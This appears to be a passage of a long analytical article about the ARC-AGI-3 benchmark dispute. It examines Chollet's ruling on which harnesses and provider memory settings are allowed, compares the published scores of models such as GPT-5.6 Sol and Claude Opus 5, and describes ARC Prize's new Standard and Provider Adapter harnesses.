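| Models behind a general-purpose API | Allowed, since they are part of that API |
| No tailored model configuration | Unclear, since "tailored" could mean tailored to the model or to the benchmark |
| The choice of tools can be tuning | Doubtful, if choosing how a model remembers is like choosing its tools |
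| Like-for-like comparison of all models | Doubtful, unless other companies' models get equivalent features |

A ban on all optional settings would have been inconsistent with ARC Prize's own practice. Its launch results list Opus 4.6 at "Max" and GPT-5.4 at "High" reasoning effort, which is an API setting. The level can change a score considerably, and the names and levels differ between companies. The foundation evidently didn't regard that choice as tailoring, probably because more reasoning effort helps with all sorts of tasks. Letting a model remember its earlier reasoning also helps with all sorts of tasks.

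In March, a user called krackers complained in the Symbolica thread that the paper never defined which harnesses were valid. Another user, osti, asked whether the ordinary ChatGPT app would count as having a harness, since it also calls tools while it reasons. The answer mattered little while official scores stayed below 2%, but OpenAI's post in July made it important.

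## What Chollet ruled, and how the line sorts real cases

Chollet answered OpenAI publicly, and The Decoder added his answer to its article on the dispute. He barred harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He accepted general-purpose settings as long as nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and they are "available to all API users".

The Decoder quotes Chollet's answer in fragments and connects them with its own words. "General-purpose API settings" is the outlet's paraphrase, as are its names for the two categories, "off limits" and "fair game". The quoted conditions are precise enough to apply to real systems, but the word "settings" is weak evidence of what Chollet meant, because he may have used a different one.

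Chollet's answer carried authority because he created the benchmark, but it was a reply in a public argument and did not change any policy. ARC Prize's written testing policy did not address such settings until September. The same article reports a more defensive statement from ARC Prize, which said that official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The two statements are compatible because ARC Prize was describing how it had tested models, while Chollet was describing what it could accept.

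Chollet also mentioned "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how best to test its models, especially about compaction, and welcomed the company's progress towards an answer. So ARC Prize and OpenAI had discussed compaction but had not settled how to use it.

### Unequal settings

When each model runs with its own provider's features, the models are no longer tested under quite the same conditions. One provider may condense long conversations well, another may do it badly, and a third may not offer the feature at all. Chollet called this "a potential parity issue" but found it acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

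ARC Prize already tolerated a similar inequality in reasoning effort. Sol's official 7.8% came from a run at maximum effort, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% came from a run at High. Readers can see from the reported settings that the conditions differed, but they can't work out what Opus 5 would have scored at maximum effort. Reporting is similarly limited for compaction, because a tester can publish the threshold but nobody outside the company can read what the condensed version kept.

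Cost is part of the condition because a company could otherwise gain points with settings that use far more computing power. OpenAI only partly met the condition in its post. It named both settings (the reasoning effort and the limit of 175,000 tokens) and reported the drop in output tokens, but it gave no price for either run.

### Purpose, knowledge and availability

Chollet's wording contains three separate tests:

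- **Purpose:** did someone build this software for ARC-AGI-3?
- **Knowledge:** does it contain information about the benchmark?
- **Availability:** can every API customer switch it on?

Chollet's ruling excludes a harness that fails either the purpose test or the knowledge test, and allows a setting that passes both the purpose test and the availability test. He applied the knowledge test only to harnesses, probably because a setting not made for the benchmark is unlikely to contain facts about it.

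Each test excludes cases that the others miss. A developer could study the games and design a memory tool to suit them without mentioning them in the code, and only the purpose test would exclude it. The knowledge test excludes a general game-playing program to which someone later adds advice on ARC-AGI-3. The availability test matters because a provider controls its own servers. It could give ARC Prize's test account a special mode that no customer can use, and outsiders would have no way to see it.

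Retained reasoning and compaction pass all three. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex, where people write emails and software, and its guide to compaction predates GPT-5.6. Both features work on any text, whether a puzzle grid or a contract. Any paying developer can switch them on, and OpenAI recommends them to everyone who builds on its API.

Besides changing two settings, OpenAI wrote its own harness to connect Sol to the games. The Decoder calls it "OpenAI's custom harness" in its caption for the chart of results. Chollet's phrase was "custom-made to *solve* the benchmark", and code that passes frames and key presses back and forth doesn't solve anything. ARC Prize had to write the same sort of code itself. If Chollet had counted all software written for ARC-AGI-3 as custom-made, he would have had to reject the result, however general the two settings were.

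### How much may a harness know?

Taken literally, the ban on "knowledge about the benchmark format" would exclude ARC Prize's own harness. ARC Prize's documentation shows that the harness has to recognise action names and click coordinates to relay moves. The ban must therefore refer to knowledge beyond the interface.

The prompt for PRO-LONG, the Duke team's harness with a searchable log, shows how much more a harness can contain. Fox and colleagues print the full prompt, which is only about 30 lines long but covers several kinds of information.

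| Kind of information | What PRO-LONG's prompt includes | Does a model need it to make a move? |
|---|---|---|
| How to send an action | The names of the actions and the range of the coordinates | Yes |
| What the actions do | ACTION1 to ACTION4 are up, down, left and right; ACTION5 interacts | No |
| What counts towards the result | Use as few actions as possible; actions still count after a reset | No |
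| What the games have in common | Most have a step budget or timer that resets the level | No |
| How to study a frame | Find connected shapes and test whether each is a player, a wall or a goal | No |

Chollet did not say which knowledge in this range is forbidden. The narrowest workable reading permits only the first row, because a player can discover the rest by playing, and the benchmark measures that discovery. Information about scoring is also an advantage, because a model told that each action affects its score may think longer before it moves. OpenAI notes that models in its own tests were not told how they would be scored.

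Some evidence suggests that Chollet reads the test strictly. In March, he called Symbolica's harness entirely specific to ARC-AGI-3 and cited its prompts as proof, though they explained how to approach the games and did not give away solutions. A harness can apparently fail the test just for including general advice.

### A general setting tuned to one benchmark

A developer can also fit a general setting to a particular benchmark. The compaction threshold, for example, is the length at which the provider condenses a conversation. Every API customer can choose it freely, and every value passes the three tests. But a developer could run the public games at ten thresholds, keep the one that scores best, and present it as an ordinary setting.

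Fox and colleagues tested the effect of the compaction threshold by running GPT-5.5 in Codex on the public games and lowering the threshold from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. The version without a log did steadily worse as the threshold fell. PRO-LONG, which can look up old frames in its log, scored 44.3% at the lowest threshold and 41.2% at the highest, a difference small enough to be chance. So the best threshold depends on what other memory the model has and how long the games run.

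Chance makes the problem worse. GPT-5.5 with PRO-LONG averaged 41.2% over five runs, but counting only its best attempt at each game gives 60.1%. A tester who tries many thresholds and reports one is partly selecting a lucky run. Testing on hidden games removes that luck if the tester fixes the threshold beforehand, but a threshold well suited to long games with large grids would still help there.

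OpenAI apparently copied its limit from ARC Prize rather than finding it through such a search, since it used 175,000 tokens where ARC Prize had used 175,000 characters. Chollet's condition would require a company to report its threshold, but not how many others it had tried. The older ban on "tailored model configuration" fits this case better than anything in his reply. ARC Prize could solve the problem simply by using each provider's default or fixing one value in advance.

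### Code execution behind the API

A bigger gap concerns tools. Some providers let developers turn on an API option that runs code for the model on the provider's servers. Providers didn't build this option for ARC-AGI-3, it contains no knowledge of the games, and it is open to all customers, so by Chollet's wording it should be as acceptable as compaction.

ARC Prize keeps tools such as code execution off by default under its current policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, and promises to declare any exception. It separately rules out web search because a search could leak the hidden games.

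The distinction has a large effect on scores. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the game log and then added tools one group at a time.

| What the model could do with the log | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Read it | 23.1% |
| Also search it for text patterns | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

Python added 11 points, more than any other step. A model that can run code can count cells exactly, simulate a game and search thousands of routes before it makes a move.

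ARC Prize's comparison with human players offers a better reason to separate memory from tools than Chollet's three tests do. As ARC Prize pointed out in September, people who took the test had no code interpreter or scratch pad. They could still remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so retained reasoning, unlike a code interpreter, gives a model something that every human tester had. Compaction is also roughly comparable to how a person remembers the lesson of an early level without remembering every move. Chollet doesn't make this argument in his reply, at least as The Decoder quotes it, but it would explain why ARC Prize accepts general-purpose memory options and withholds general-purpose tools.

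### One model, three harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol has public-set scores under three sets of software, which makes it the clearest illustration of where Chollet drew the line.

| Software around Sol | Score on the public games | Under Chollet's wording |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% | Allowed |
| OpenAI's harness with the two settings | 38.3% | Allowed |
| Schema | 95.35% | Barred |

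Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues published in July, fails the purpose test under any interpretation. It makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan moves inside the program. Fox and colleagues describe how, with Anthropic's models, Schema replaces the standard tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with twelve of its own, including one that tests the program against past frames.

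Its score is also slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues ran each game once, repeated any that scored below 80 with Sol set to a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. But the gap between 38.3% and 95.35% is far too large to come from second attempts alone. The model's weights were the same in all three cases, so most of what Sol can achieve on these games with outside help depends on methods the ruling bars.

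### PRO-LONG: a general method with specific advice

Three other systems scored close to 100%, but their makers present them as general methods or products. All three results come from the 25 public games, so they are not directly comparable with official scores.

| System | Model | Public-set score |
|---|---|---|
| PRO-LONG | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 94.6%, or 97.4% with the better of two attempts |
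| Strands | Claude Opus 5 | 99.95% |
| AVO | Claude Opus 5 | 100% |

PRO-LONG's coding agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace where it can run code. For the scores in the table, Fox and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 actions per game and spent about $1,500 on the single attempts and at least $1,750 in total. They limited most comparisons to 500 actions, and Fable 5 scored 82.1% under that limit, counting the better of two attempts.

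The purpose test is inconclusive here. The log is a general idea, and it also helped on NetHack, but the team wrote a new prompt with specific advice for each game. The NetHack prompt includes a warning that death is permanent, an explanation of when prayer helps, and a description of the dungeon's side branches.

PRO-LONG fails the knowledge test more plainly, because its ARC-AGI-3 prompt contains the hints about timers, actions and shapes. The version without a log received the same hints and still scored much lower, so the hints can't explain the log's benefit. PRO-LONG might therefore keep much of its advantage without the hints. It would then pass the knowledge test and arguably the purpose test, but it still wouldn't be an API setting, and Chollet didn't rule on software of that kind in his reply.

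ARC Prize itself used PRO-LONG to study OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra. In the maze game tu93, Astra first wrote a program to navigate, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. ARC Prize advised readers to treat such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

That advice is sound, but the example complicates Chollet's argument from March that a true AGI would build its own harness if it needed one. Astra built much of its own harness as soon as it had somewhere to run code. People supplied the sandbox, the log and a page of advice, and Astra wrote the software to handle each game.

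### Strands: a production toolkit with a game adapter

Strands is an open-source software development kit (SDK), a set of components for building AI agents. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* advertises the result as coming from the same minimal harness that developers use in their products every day. Opus 5 finished every level without seeing a screenshot and wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games.

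The code in the same post shows a second layer around the general part of Strands, which calls the model, lets it use tools and repeats. This second layer stores the latest frame in one file and the history in another, and asks the model for a list of moves in the format ACTION1 or ACTION6(30,40). It loads its tools through a function called `make_prolong_tools` and, according to a code comment, clears a file because PRO-LONG does so. The developers evidently used Strands to rebuild PRO-LONG, a harness that already worked on ARC-AGI-3.

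The advertisement is therefore accurate about Strands itself but misleading about the whole system. A company that installed Strands to answer customer emails would get the loop and the basic tools, but would have no use for the game log or the list of moves. The toolkit passes the purpose test, but the full system that scored 99.95% probably fails it.

Whether the system passes on knowledge depends on the instructions given to the model. Action names alone are part of the interface, but the system fails if its developers also copied PRO-LONG's advice about timers and shapes. The code in the post calls a function that builds these instructions but doesn't show their text.

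Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with the official 30.16% for Opus 5 and concludes that a model without a harness leaves a lot of intelligence unused. But the two tests differed in several ways. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on the semi-private games, without code execution and with its own minimal harness. The toolkit explains only part of the 70-point gap, and nobody has measured how much.

### AVO: an agent from another field

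The best case for a general-purpose harness comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. On 21 August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced in *NVIDIA AVO Reaches 100% on ARC-AGI-3* that its research agent, Agentic Variation Operators, had finished all 183 levels of the public games with Opus 5 in 6,624 actions. VISTA, an earlier harness also reported to have a perfect score with Opus 5, needed 7,542.

NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. In one study, the agent worked on its own for seven days, explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of a kernel, the best of which ran up to 10.5% faster than a leading alternative. AVO has a memory that persists when the model's context fills up, and a supervisor that intervenes when the agent keeps repeating itself without making progress. Neither feature is specific to puzzle games, so the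 core of AVO passes the purpose test more convincingly than PRO-LONG or the ARC-AGI-3 version of Strands.

The connection to the games is less clear-cut. NVIDIA wrote its own version but took several elements from VISTA, whose design had already worked well on this benchmark. It did not add a layer for modelling the games' rules, because that would have been specific to ARC-AGI-3. The agent received the frames as text, along with a list of available actions, but no description of the rules or goals. If that was all it received, AVO may pass the knowledge test as well.

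The agent's design leaves room for more. *AVO* (2026), the paper that introduced the system in March, defines one step of its search as

new version = Agent(*P*, *K*, *f*)

Here *P* is the list of earlier solutions and their scores, *K* is a knowledge base for the field, and *f* is the function that scores a solution. For GPU kernels, *K* could hold technical manuals. The same general agent would pass Chollet's knowledge test if *K* were empty and fail if *K* were full of notes on the public games. NVIDIA's post emphasises that domain knowledge is not what carried over from one field to the other, but it doesn't describe what *K* contained for the games.

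AVO does not meet the availability condition in any case, because it is a research project that Anthropic's customers can't switch on when calling Opus 5. Chollet's permission for API settings therefore doesn't cover it. Failing this condition doesn't make AVO a barred harness, since he barred only those that fail the purpose or knowledge condition. AVO falls between his two categories, and ARC Prize's community leaderboard is the natural place for it.

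NVIDIA notes that its result used a different reasoning setting, agent and test conditions from the official score of about 30%, so the gap between the two doesn't measure what AVO contributed. After publication, it reworded the post to make it clearer that the result covers only the public games.

### Ordinary coding agents

The same gap affects widely available products such as Codex and Claude Code, which are neither API settings nor custom-made for ARC-AGI-3. A user asked in March whether the ordinary ChatGPT app would count as a harness, and Chollet didn't answer that in his July reply either.

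*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a set-up close to the boundary. A single Codex agent works in a Linux environment with files and Python, and chooses all the ordinary moves itself. A thin controller starts the game, restarts levels and sends prompts, but contains no solving logic. These parts look general, but the custom-made part of such a system can consist entirely of a few paragraphs in the prompt. The study's four versions differ in their prompts, some of which require the agent to maintain particular files or to simplify its account of the game.

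Even an ordinary agent has a large effect on scores. According to Fox and colleagues, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 24.0% on the public games without PRO-LONG's log, while GPT-5.5's official score on the semi-private games was 0.43%. The game sets differ and the Codex prompt included the hints about timers and shapes, so the gap doesn't measure the agent's effect alone. Still, it suggests that the decision on general agents matters at least as much as the decision on compaction.

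OpenAI's argument that tests should match everyday use of its products favors allowing such agents. Codex, with its files and code, would match everyday use even better. Chollet accepted the settings but not this reasoning. His own conditions concern how a feature came about and who can use it, not whether the test resembles everyday use.

Automatically tailored harnesses are another difficult case. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested a method in which software repeatedly revises a harness. When the software could revise the whole harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 77.5% on the public games, compared with 43.3% for a VISTA-based baseline. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the score rose from 21.1% to 38.2%.

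Chollet's phrase "custom-made" applies whether a person or software makes the harness, so a harness that software fitted to ARC-AGI-3 before the test should fail just like one that a person fitted. His reply has no rule for fitting that happens during the test. A model that starts an unfamiliar game with a general workspace and builds what it needs is doing the learning that ARC Prize wants to measure, although the human testers had no such workspace.

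## What the ruling implied for GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%

ARC Prize measured Sol's official 7.8% without retained reasoning or compaction, both of which Chollet later accepted. If these settings help on the hidden games as they did on the public ones, Sol would have scored higher under conditions he considers fair. The 7.8% is still valid, because Chollet allowed such settings but didn't require them. Similarly, a score at low reasoning effort is valid for that effort level, though nobody would take it for the model's best.

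The Decoder went further, interpreting Chollet's remarks as in effect conceding that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. But in the remarks it quotes, Chollet mentions neither the 7.8% nor any unfairness. His remark about the long exchange with OpenAI over compaction suggests a problem that neither side had solved rather than a mistake by ARC Prize. The Decoder doesn't report when the exchange began. If it began before ARC Prize published the score on 9 July, OpenAI had a chance to raise the problem earlier.

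ARC Prize defended its standard approach as the fair way to compare models. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, gives a fuller version of this defense without naming its source. In that version, each main leaderboard entry should consist of a model and its reasoning settings, without agent software such as Codex or Claude Code, and the same method should apply to every provider.

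In September, ARC Prize explained why it still wanted such a test. Its harness gives the model all the information needed to solve each game, and the model decides what to keep in its visible notes. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. On this view, a model should lose points for taking poor notes.

The official harness clearly put Sol at a disadvantage compared with OpenAI's own products. Whether it also put OpenAI at a disadvantage to Anthropic depends on how much Claude Opus 5 lost in the same harness.

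### Sol's notes and its failures

Sol could still keep notes in its visible replies, and ARC Prize had clarified this in its prompt before Sol came out, around the time it tested Opus 4.8. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the new prompt explicitly invites the model to write down context for later turns alongside its action. The prompt also states that the harness will carry out the last action mentioned, so a model can discuss several keys in its notes and still make its choice clear.

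ARC Prize said it would use the new prompt from then on, so Sol presumably received it in July. At least once, Sol did what the prompt invited it to do. Alberto reproduces a passage from the public game lp85 in which Sol writes that the horizontal tracks move independently and gives a plan to move one tile out of the way before moving another. The passage ends with a click, so it is probably a visible reply, in which case the harness would have carried the plan forward.

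This complicates OpenAI's claim that the model had to work out the game again on every move, though OpenAI also says the notes it found in the record were brief.

OpenAI's result with the two settings also casts doubt on ARC Prize's diagnosis that Sol understood most games but failed at planning. A model that plans well but writes too little down would fail in the same way in a harness that discards its private plans after every move. The result suggests that lost memory explains much of the failure. It can't explain all of it, because Sol was still more than 60 points short of a full score with both settings on.

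### Comparing the scores

Four scores came up repeatedly in the dispute, and they come from different tests.

| Model | Games | Harness | Who ran the test | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | ARC Prize's official harness | ARC Prize | Max | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | ARC Prize's official harness | Not stated | Max | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with the two settings | OpenAI | Max | 38.3% |
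| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | ARC Prize's official harness | ARC Prize | High | 30.2% |

OpenAI doesn't say who ran the 13.3% test. Agentpedia, a website with guides for AI developers, attributes it to OpenAI, but the figure matches the 13.33% that Zeng and colleagues had already reported. Either way, 13.3% is the right baseline for the 38.3%, because both scores come from the public games.

The like-for-like gain is therefore 38.3 / 13.3, or about 2.9 times, which agrees with OpenAI's claim that its score had tripled. Some readers took the effect of the settings to be 4.9 times, which is 38.3 / 7.8. Noqta opens its post with the 7.8% and 38.3% scores and says the harness was worth about five times the model's score. It later correctly reports a rise from 13.3% to 38.3%, but returns to "five times the score" in the next paragraph.

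The inflated figure combines two changes:

38.3 / 7.8 = (13.3 / 7.8) × (38.3 / 13.3) ≈ 1.7 × 2.9 ≈ 4.9

The factor of 1.7 comes from moving from the semi-private games to the public ones, with no change of harness. Only the factor of 2.9 comes from OpenAI's changes. Noqta's closing claim that the harness was worth 30 points has the same flaw. About 25 of those points are the difference between the two public-set scores, and the other 5.5 come from the change of games.

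Even the correct figure measures a model together with its software. Agentpedia warns against saying that the model had "tripled in intelligence", because its weights were the same in both runs.

The Decoder instead compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% and wrote that Sol was beating Opus 5. OpenAI's post doesn't mention Opus 5, though the comparison could come from the posts on X that The Decoder also cites. The two scores can't be used to rank the models, because they differ in the games, the harness and the reasoning effort. If ARC Prize's account of its standard approach is accurate, Opus 5 also ran without OpenAI's settings or any Anthropic equivalent.

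OpenAI's experiment doesn't show whether Sol would have beaten Opus 5 on the semi-private games with both settings on. If the settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9 there too, it would get about 22%, well below Opus 5. If they instead added 25 points, it would get about 33%, slightly above Opus 5, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either calculation.

A fairer comparison would need Opus 5's score on the public games in the official harness, or Sol's score on the semi-private games with the two settings. ARC Prize reports that Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten before, but does not give the model's overall score on the public games. Five finished games could be worth from a few points to about 20, depending on how many actions the model used.

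### Which set is harder

Converting scores reliably between the public and semi-private sets would at least require knowing which set is harder, and ARC Prize has given contradictory answers. In its spring paper, it said the public games are easier by design. By November 2026, its *Official Testing Policy* stated that "The public demo is harder than the Semi-Private set", which implies that a system should score higher on the semi-private games.

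Sol's own results fit the paper better, since the model scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the same harness. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, also says in a disclaimer to its public-set results that the private games are harder. But the evidence from Sol is weak, because one or two lucky games could account for the whole 5.5-point gap. A completed game is worth 4 points on the public set and about 1.8 on the semi-private set.

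Both descriptions could be true for different models. If the public set has easier opening levels but a few especially difficult games, a weak model would do better there and a strong one would do worse. ARC Prize may also have changed its view after testing more capable systems. It doesn't explain the difference in the policy or publish enough scores from both sets to show which explanation is right.

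Under its policy, ARC Prize accepts a new high score from an outside developer only if the public and semi-private results are in "good agreement", which for ARC-AGI-3 means within 15 percentage points of each other. The limit is 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, whose sets the foundation matched much more closely in difficulty.

ARC Prize's rule is meant to catch systems that fit the public games too closely, not to predict scores, but it shows how loosely public and semi-private scores are related. Under the rule, a public score of 38.3% would be in good agreement with any semi-private score from 23.3% to 53.3%. Opus 5's 30.2% is well inside that range, so the rule doesn't settle which model would score higher.

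### OpenAI's estimate for human testers

OpenAI's post also compares Sol with the average human tester, whose score it estimates at 48%. Sol's 38.3% is about 10 points lower, and its 13.3% in the official harness is just over a quarter of the human score. OpenAI gives this estimate alongside its public-set results, so it is a poor comparison for the official 7.8% or for Opus 5's 30.2%.

The estimate is much lower than the human scores readers usually saw. Alberto wrote in July that people reliably score above 90%. ARC Prize advertises a human score of 100%, but that means only that people have solved every game. Agentpedia distinguishes OpenAI's average from ARC Prize's formal baseline, which is a separate median for each level.

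The scoring formula should produce an average well below 100%. About half of the people who finished a level needed more actions than the median, and anyone who didn't finish it scores zero on it. Someone who finished every level but took 44% more actions than the baseline each time would score (1 / 1.44)², or about 48%.

The testing conditions, which included a time limit that Sol did not have, probably lowered the human average too. ARC Prize reports that its participants attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes per game. They earned $115 for the session and $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish games quickly but no direct reward for using few actions. A person who gave up on a slow game to try another would lower the average.

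OpenAI did not publish its calculation, so it isn't clear how it treated people who abandoned a game or which version of the scoring it used. The 48% is therefore better evidence that an ordinary first-time player scores far below 100% than that Sol was exactly 10 points behind people.

### The complaint about interfaces

The most serious charge against the official score was that ARC Prize had treated OpenAI and Anthropic unequally. The Decoder described the sticking point as whether ARC Prize had used an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. It doesn't name who made the complaint.

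The charge holds only if Sol lost its reasoning between turns while Claude Opus 5 kept its own. OpenAI's account of the harness supports the claim that Sol lost its reasoning, but no published evidence shows that Claude kept its own. Anthropic offers a way to keep Claude's reasoning between turns, but it would have helped only if the harness used it.

ARC Prize's public descriptions suggest that Opus 5 earned its 30.2% without access to its earlier reasoning. The foundation said in July that official tests left out provider-specific settings, and its testing policy describes the present Standard harness as "minimal" and "provider-neutral". *When the harness decides success* reports that this version keeps only frames and visible replies. The inference assumes that the July version worked the same way for every company.

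None of these sources identifies the interface that ARC Prize used for each company in July. ARC Prize's documentation lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the routing service OpenRouter as providers, and its policy says that each model's configuration sets its name, reasoning levels and token limits. Neither specifies whether requests to OpenAI went through Chat Completions or the newer Responses API, and OpenAI's post doesn't say that ARC Prize used Chat Completions.

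The name of the interface may matter less than the complaint suggests. A harness can call the Responses API and still discard the model's reasoning by sending back only the visible text. Noqta's post includes a short program that calls the newer interface for every request but builds each one from a trimmed list of visible messages. So proof that ARC Prize used the Responses API wouldn't show that Sol kept its reasoning, and proof that it used Chat Completions wouldn't show that Claude was treated better. The harness is open source, and its code should show whether the July version returned Claude's reasoning to it on the next turn.

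Discarding private reasoning could hurt Sol more than Opus 5 even if both models were tested the same way. OpenAI says Sol's training makes it rely on its private reasoning. If Opus 5 puts more of its plans into its visible replies, discarding its private reasoning would harm its performance less. ARC Prize would count that as a real difference between the models, since it considers note-taking part of the task. OpenAI sees it as a mismatch between the test and the way people use Sol. This narrower objection doesn't depend on the complaint about unequal interfaces, which remains unproven.

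### No sign of a retest

Rerunning Sol on the semi-private games with the missing settings would have been the simplest way to find out how much their absence lowered its score. ARC Prize does not appear to have done so. In late November 2026, its results list still showed 7.78% for GPT-5.6, under the original date of 9 July.

ARC Prize didn't give the score a new status, apart from changing its general terminology. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that results now come from either the Standard harness or the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the provider's own memory features. Sol's 7.8% belongs with the Standard results because ARC Prize obtained it without those features.

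Cost is a likely reason ARC Prize left the score alone. Sol's evaluation at maximum effort had cost close to $20,000, according to Alberto. When ARC Prize revised its prompt, it had also decided not to retest the six models it had already evaluated, because it expected the API calls to cost about $40,000. The foundation now warns companies in its policy that its tests are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of optimisation based on its feedback.

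Some of Sol's roughly 18-fold improvement over GPT-5.5 may come from ARC Prize's earlier decision to change the prompt. The six models match the number in ARC Prize's official results up to May, which include GPT-5.5 at 0.43%, so GPT-5.5 received the old prompt. Sol presumably received the new one, which invited it to take notes. The prompt is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, since Opus 4.8, which ARC Prize tested when it made the change, reached only 1.5%.

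### The 7.8% in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September and announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News reports then compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, using Sol's score as a baseline again. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness, with retained reasoning and compaction, while Sol's came from a harness without either.

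Four days later, the journalist Ana Maria Constantin pointed out the mismatch in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). She wrote that the comparison had spread widely and that her own outlet, The Next Web, had printed it. The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's results list shows 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column, without naming a harness for either score.

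Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, about eight times Sol's official score. The mismatched comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% suggests an improvement of nearly 13 times. Constantin still describes the improvement that the benchmark supports as enormous. However, her headline gives the harness too much credit. The same kind of provider features had raised Sol's score to only 38.3% on the public games, so the harness can't have produced Astra's 99.9% by itself.

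In July, OpenAI had argued that the official harness made Sol look much weaker than it was. In September, the mismatch helped OpenAI, because that same low score made the step up to Astra look larger. A proper comparison, with the provider's features enabled for both models, would need a semi-private score for Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, which ARC Prize has not published.

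## From ruling to policy: two harnesses and two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for the model and announced that it would report both kinds from then on. One set came from its minimal harness, which it now calls the Standard harness. The other came from the new Provider Adapter harness, which uses the model provider's memory features. In July, according to The Decoder, ARC Prize had still defended a single standardised test.

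### What the two harnesses test

Between turns, the Standard harness carries forward only recent frames and the notes a model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also gave Astra compaction and retained reasoning, the two features that OpenAI had switched on for GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same simple interface, where each model has to choose for itself what to write down. It uses the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model plays with the context management its provider designed for it. A Provider Adapter score therefore reflects both the model and its memory system. If a Google model with Google's features beats an OpenAI model with OpenAI's, the reason may be better memory software rather than a better model.

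ARC Prize ran both tests itself and documents both harnesses in its open-source testing repository. Only the memory features belong to OpenAI. Some commentators nevertheless took the new harness for OpenAI's own, including the programmer Simon Willison, who described it as OpenAI's custom harness and the other as the default. Calling it "custom" also suggests that it was made to solve the benchmark, the kind of harness François Chollet had barred in July.

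### From Chollet's reply to a written policy

ARC Prize added the two harnesses to its official testing policy. Three outside academics review that policy: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. The table compares the policy, as it stood in late November, with Chollet's July answer.

| Point | Chollet, July 2026 | ARC Prize's policy, November 2026 |
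|---|---|---|
| Acceptable provider features | General-purpose settings | Context-management features that the provider designed |
| Features made for ARC-AGI-3 | Barred | No explicit rule |
| Who can use a feature | All API users | No rule for features, but the API must be public and widely used |
| Knowledge of the benchmark | Barred in harnesses | No test-taker should benefit from extra information or strategy |
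| Differences between providers | Acceptable if settings and cost are reported | A separate, labelled score |
| Code execution | Not mentioned | Off by default, with any exception declared |

ARC Prize kept mainly the permission to use providers' own memory features, and added the separate score. Chollet had been willing to accept unequal settings if companies reported them clearly, but the policy keeps results with such settings separate from the like-for-like comparison.

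The policy is also narrower than Chollet's wording, because it covers only context management, not other general-purpose options such as running code on the provider's servers.

In another respect the policy is looser, because it omits Chollet's conditions that a feature must not have been developed for ARC-AGI-3 and must be open to every API customer. The nearest substitute is a revenue requirement. To qualify for the verified leaderboard, a commercial API must bring in more than $10 million a month, which ARC Prize expects to create enough commercial pressure against overfitting to a benchmark. But a company with that much revenue could still tune its compaction on long puzzle games, or give ARC Prize's account a special memory mode. Chollet's wording would exclude both, but the policy does so only through its general aim of giving no test-taker an unfair advantage.

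The definition of the Provider Adapter harness is open-ended too. ARC Prize introduces retained reasoning and compaction with "such as", so it may accept other features later. For example, a provider could build a searchable archive of the whole conversation, which would give a model something close to the game log in PRO-LONG, the Duke team's harness. ARC Prize would then have to decide whether the archive was context management or a tool.

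ARC Prize's announcement also commits it to two scores more firmly than its policy does. In September, ARC Prize wrote that "we will report both". In the policy, it wrote that it "may report" results under two conditions, which leaves it free to publish only one. It may need that freedom because some providers may have no suitable features, and the outside hosting companies through which it tests some open-source models may not offer any either. Each extra run also costs money. ARC Prize promises to explain when it leaves out a reasoning level, but it makes no such promise about a missing harness. It also doesn't specify which score represents a model where there is room for only one.

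### Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games at six reasoning levels in each harness. The last two columns below follow from its figures.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points | Saving with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 | 34% |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 | 51% |
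| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 | 54% |
| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 | 60% |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 | 44% |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 | 53% |

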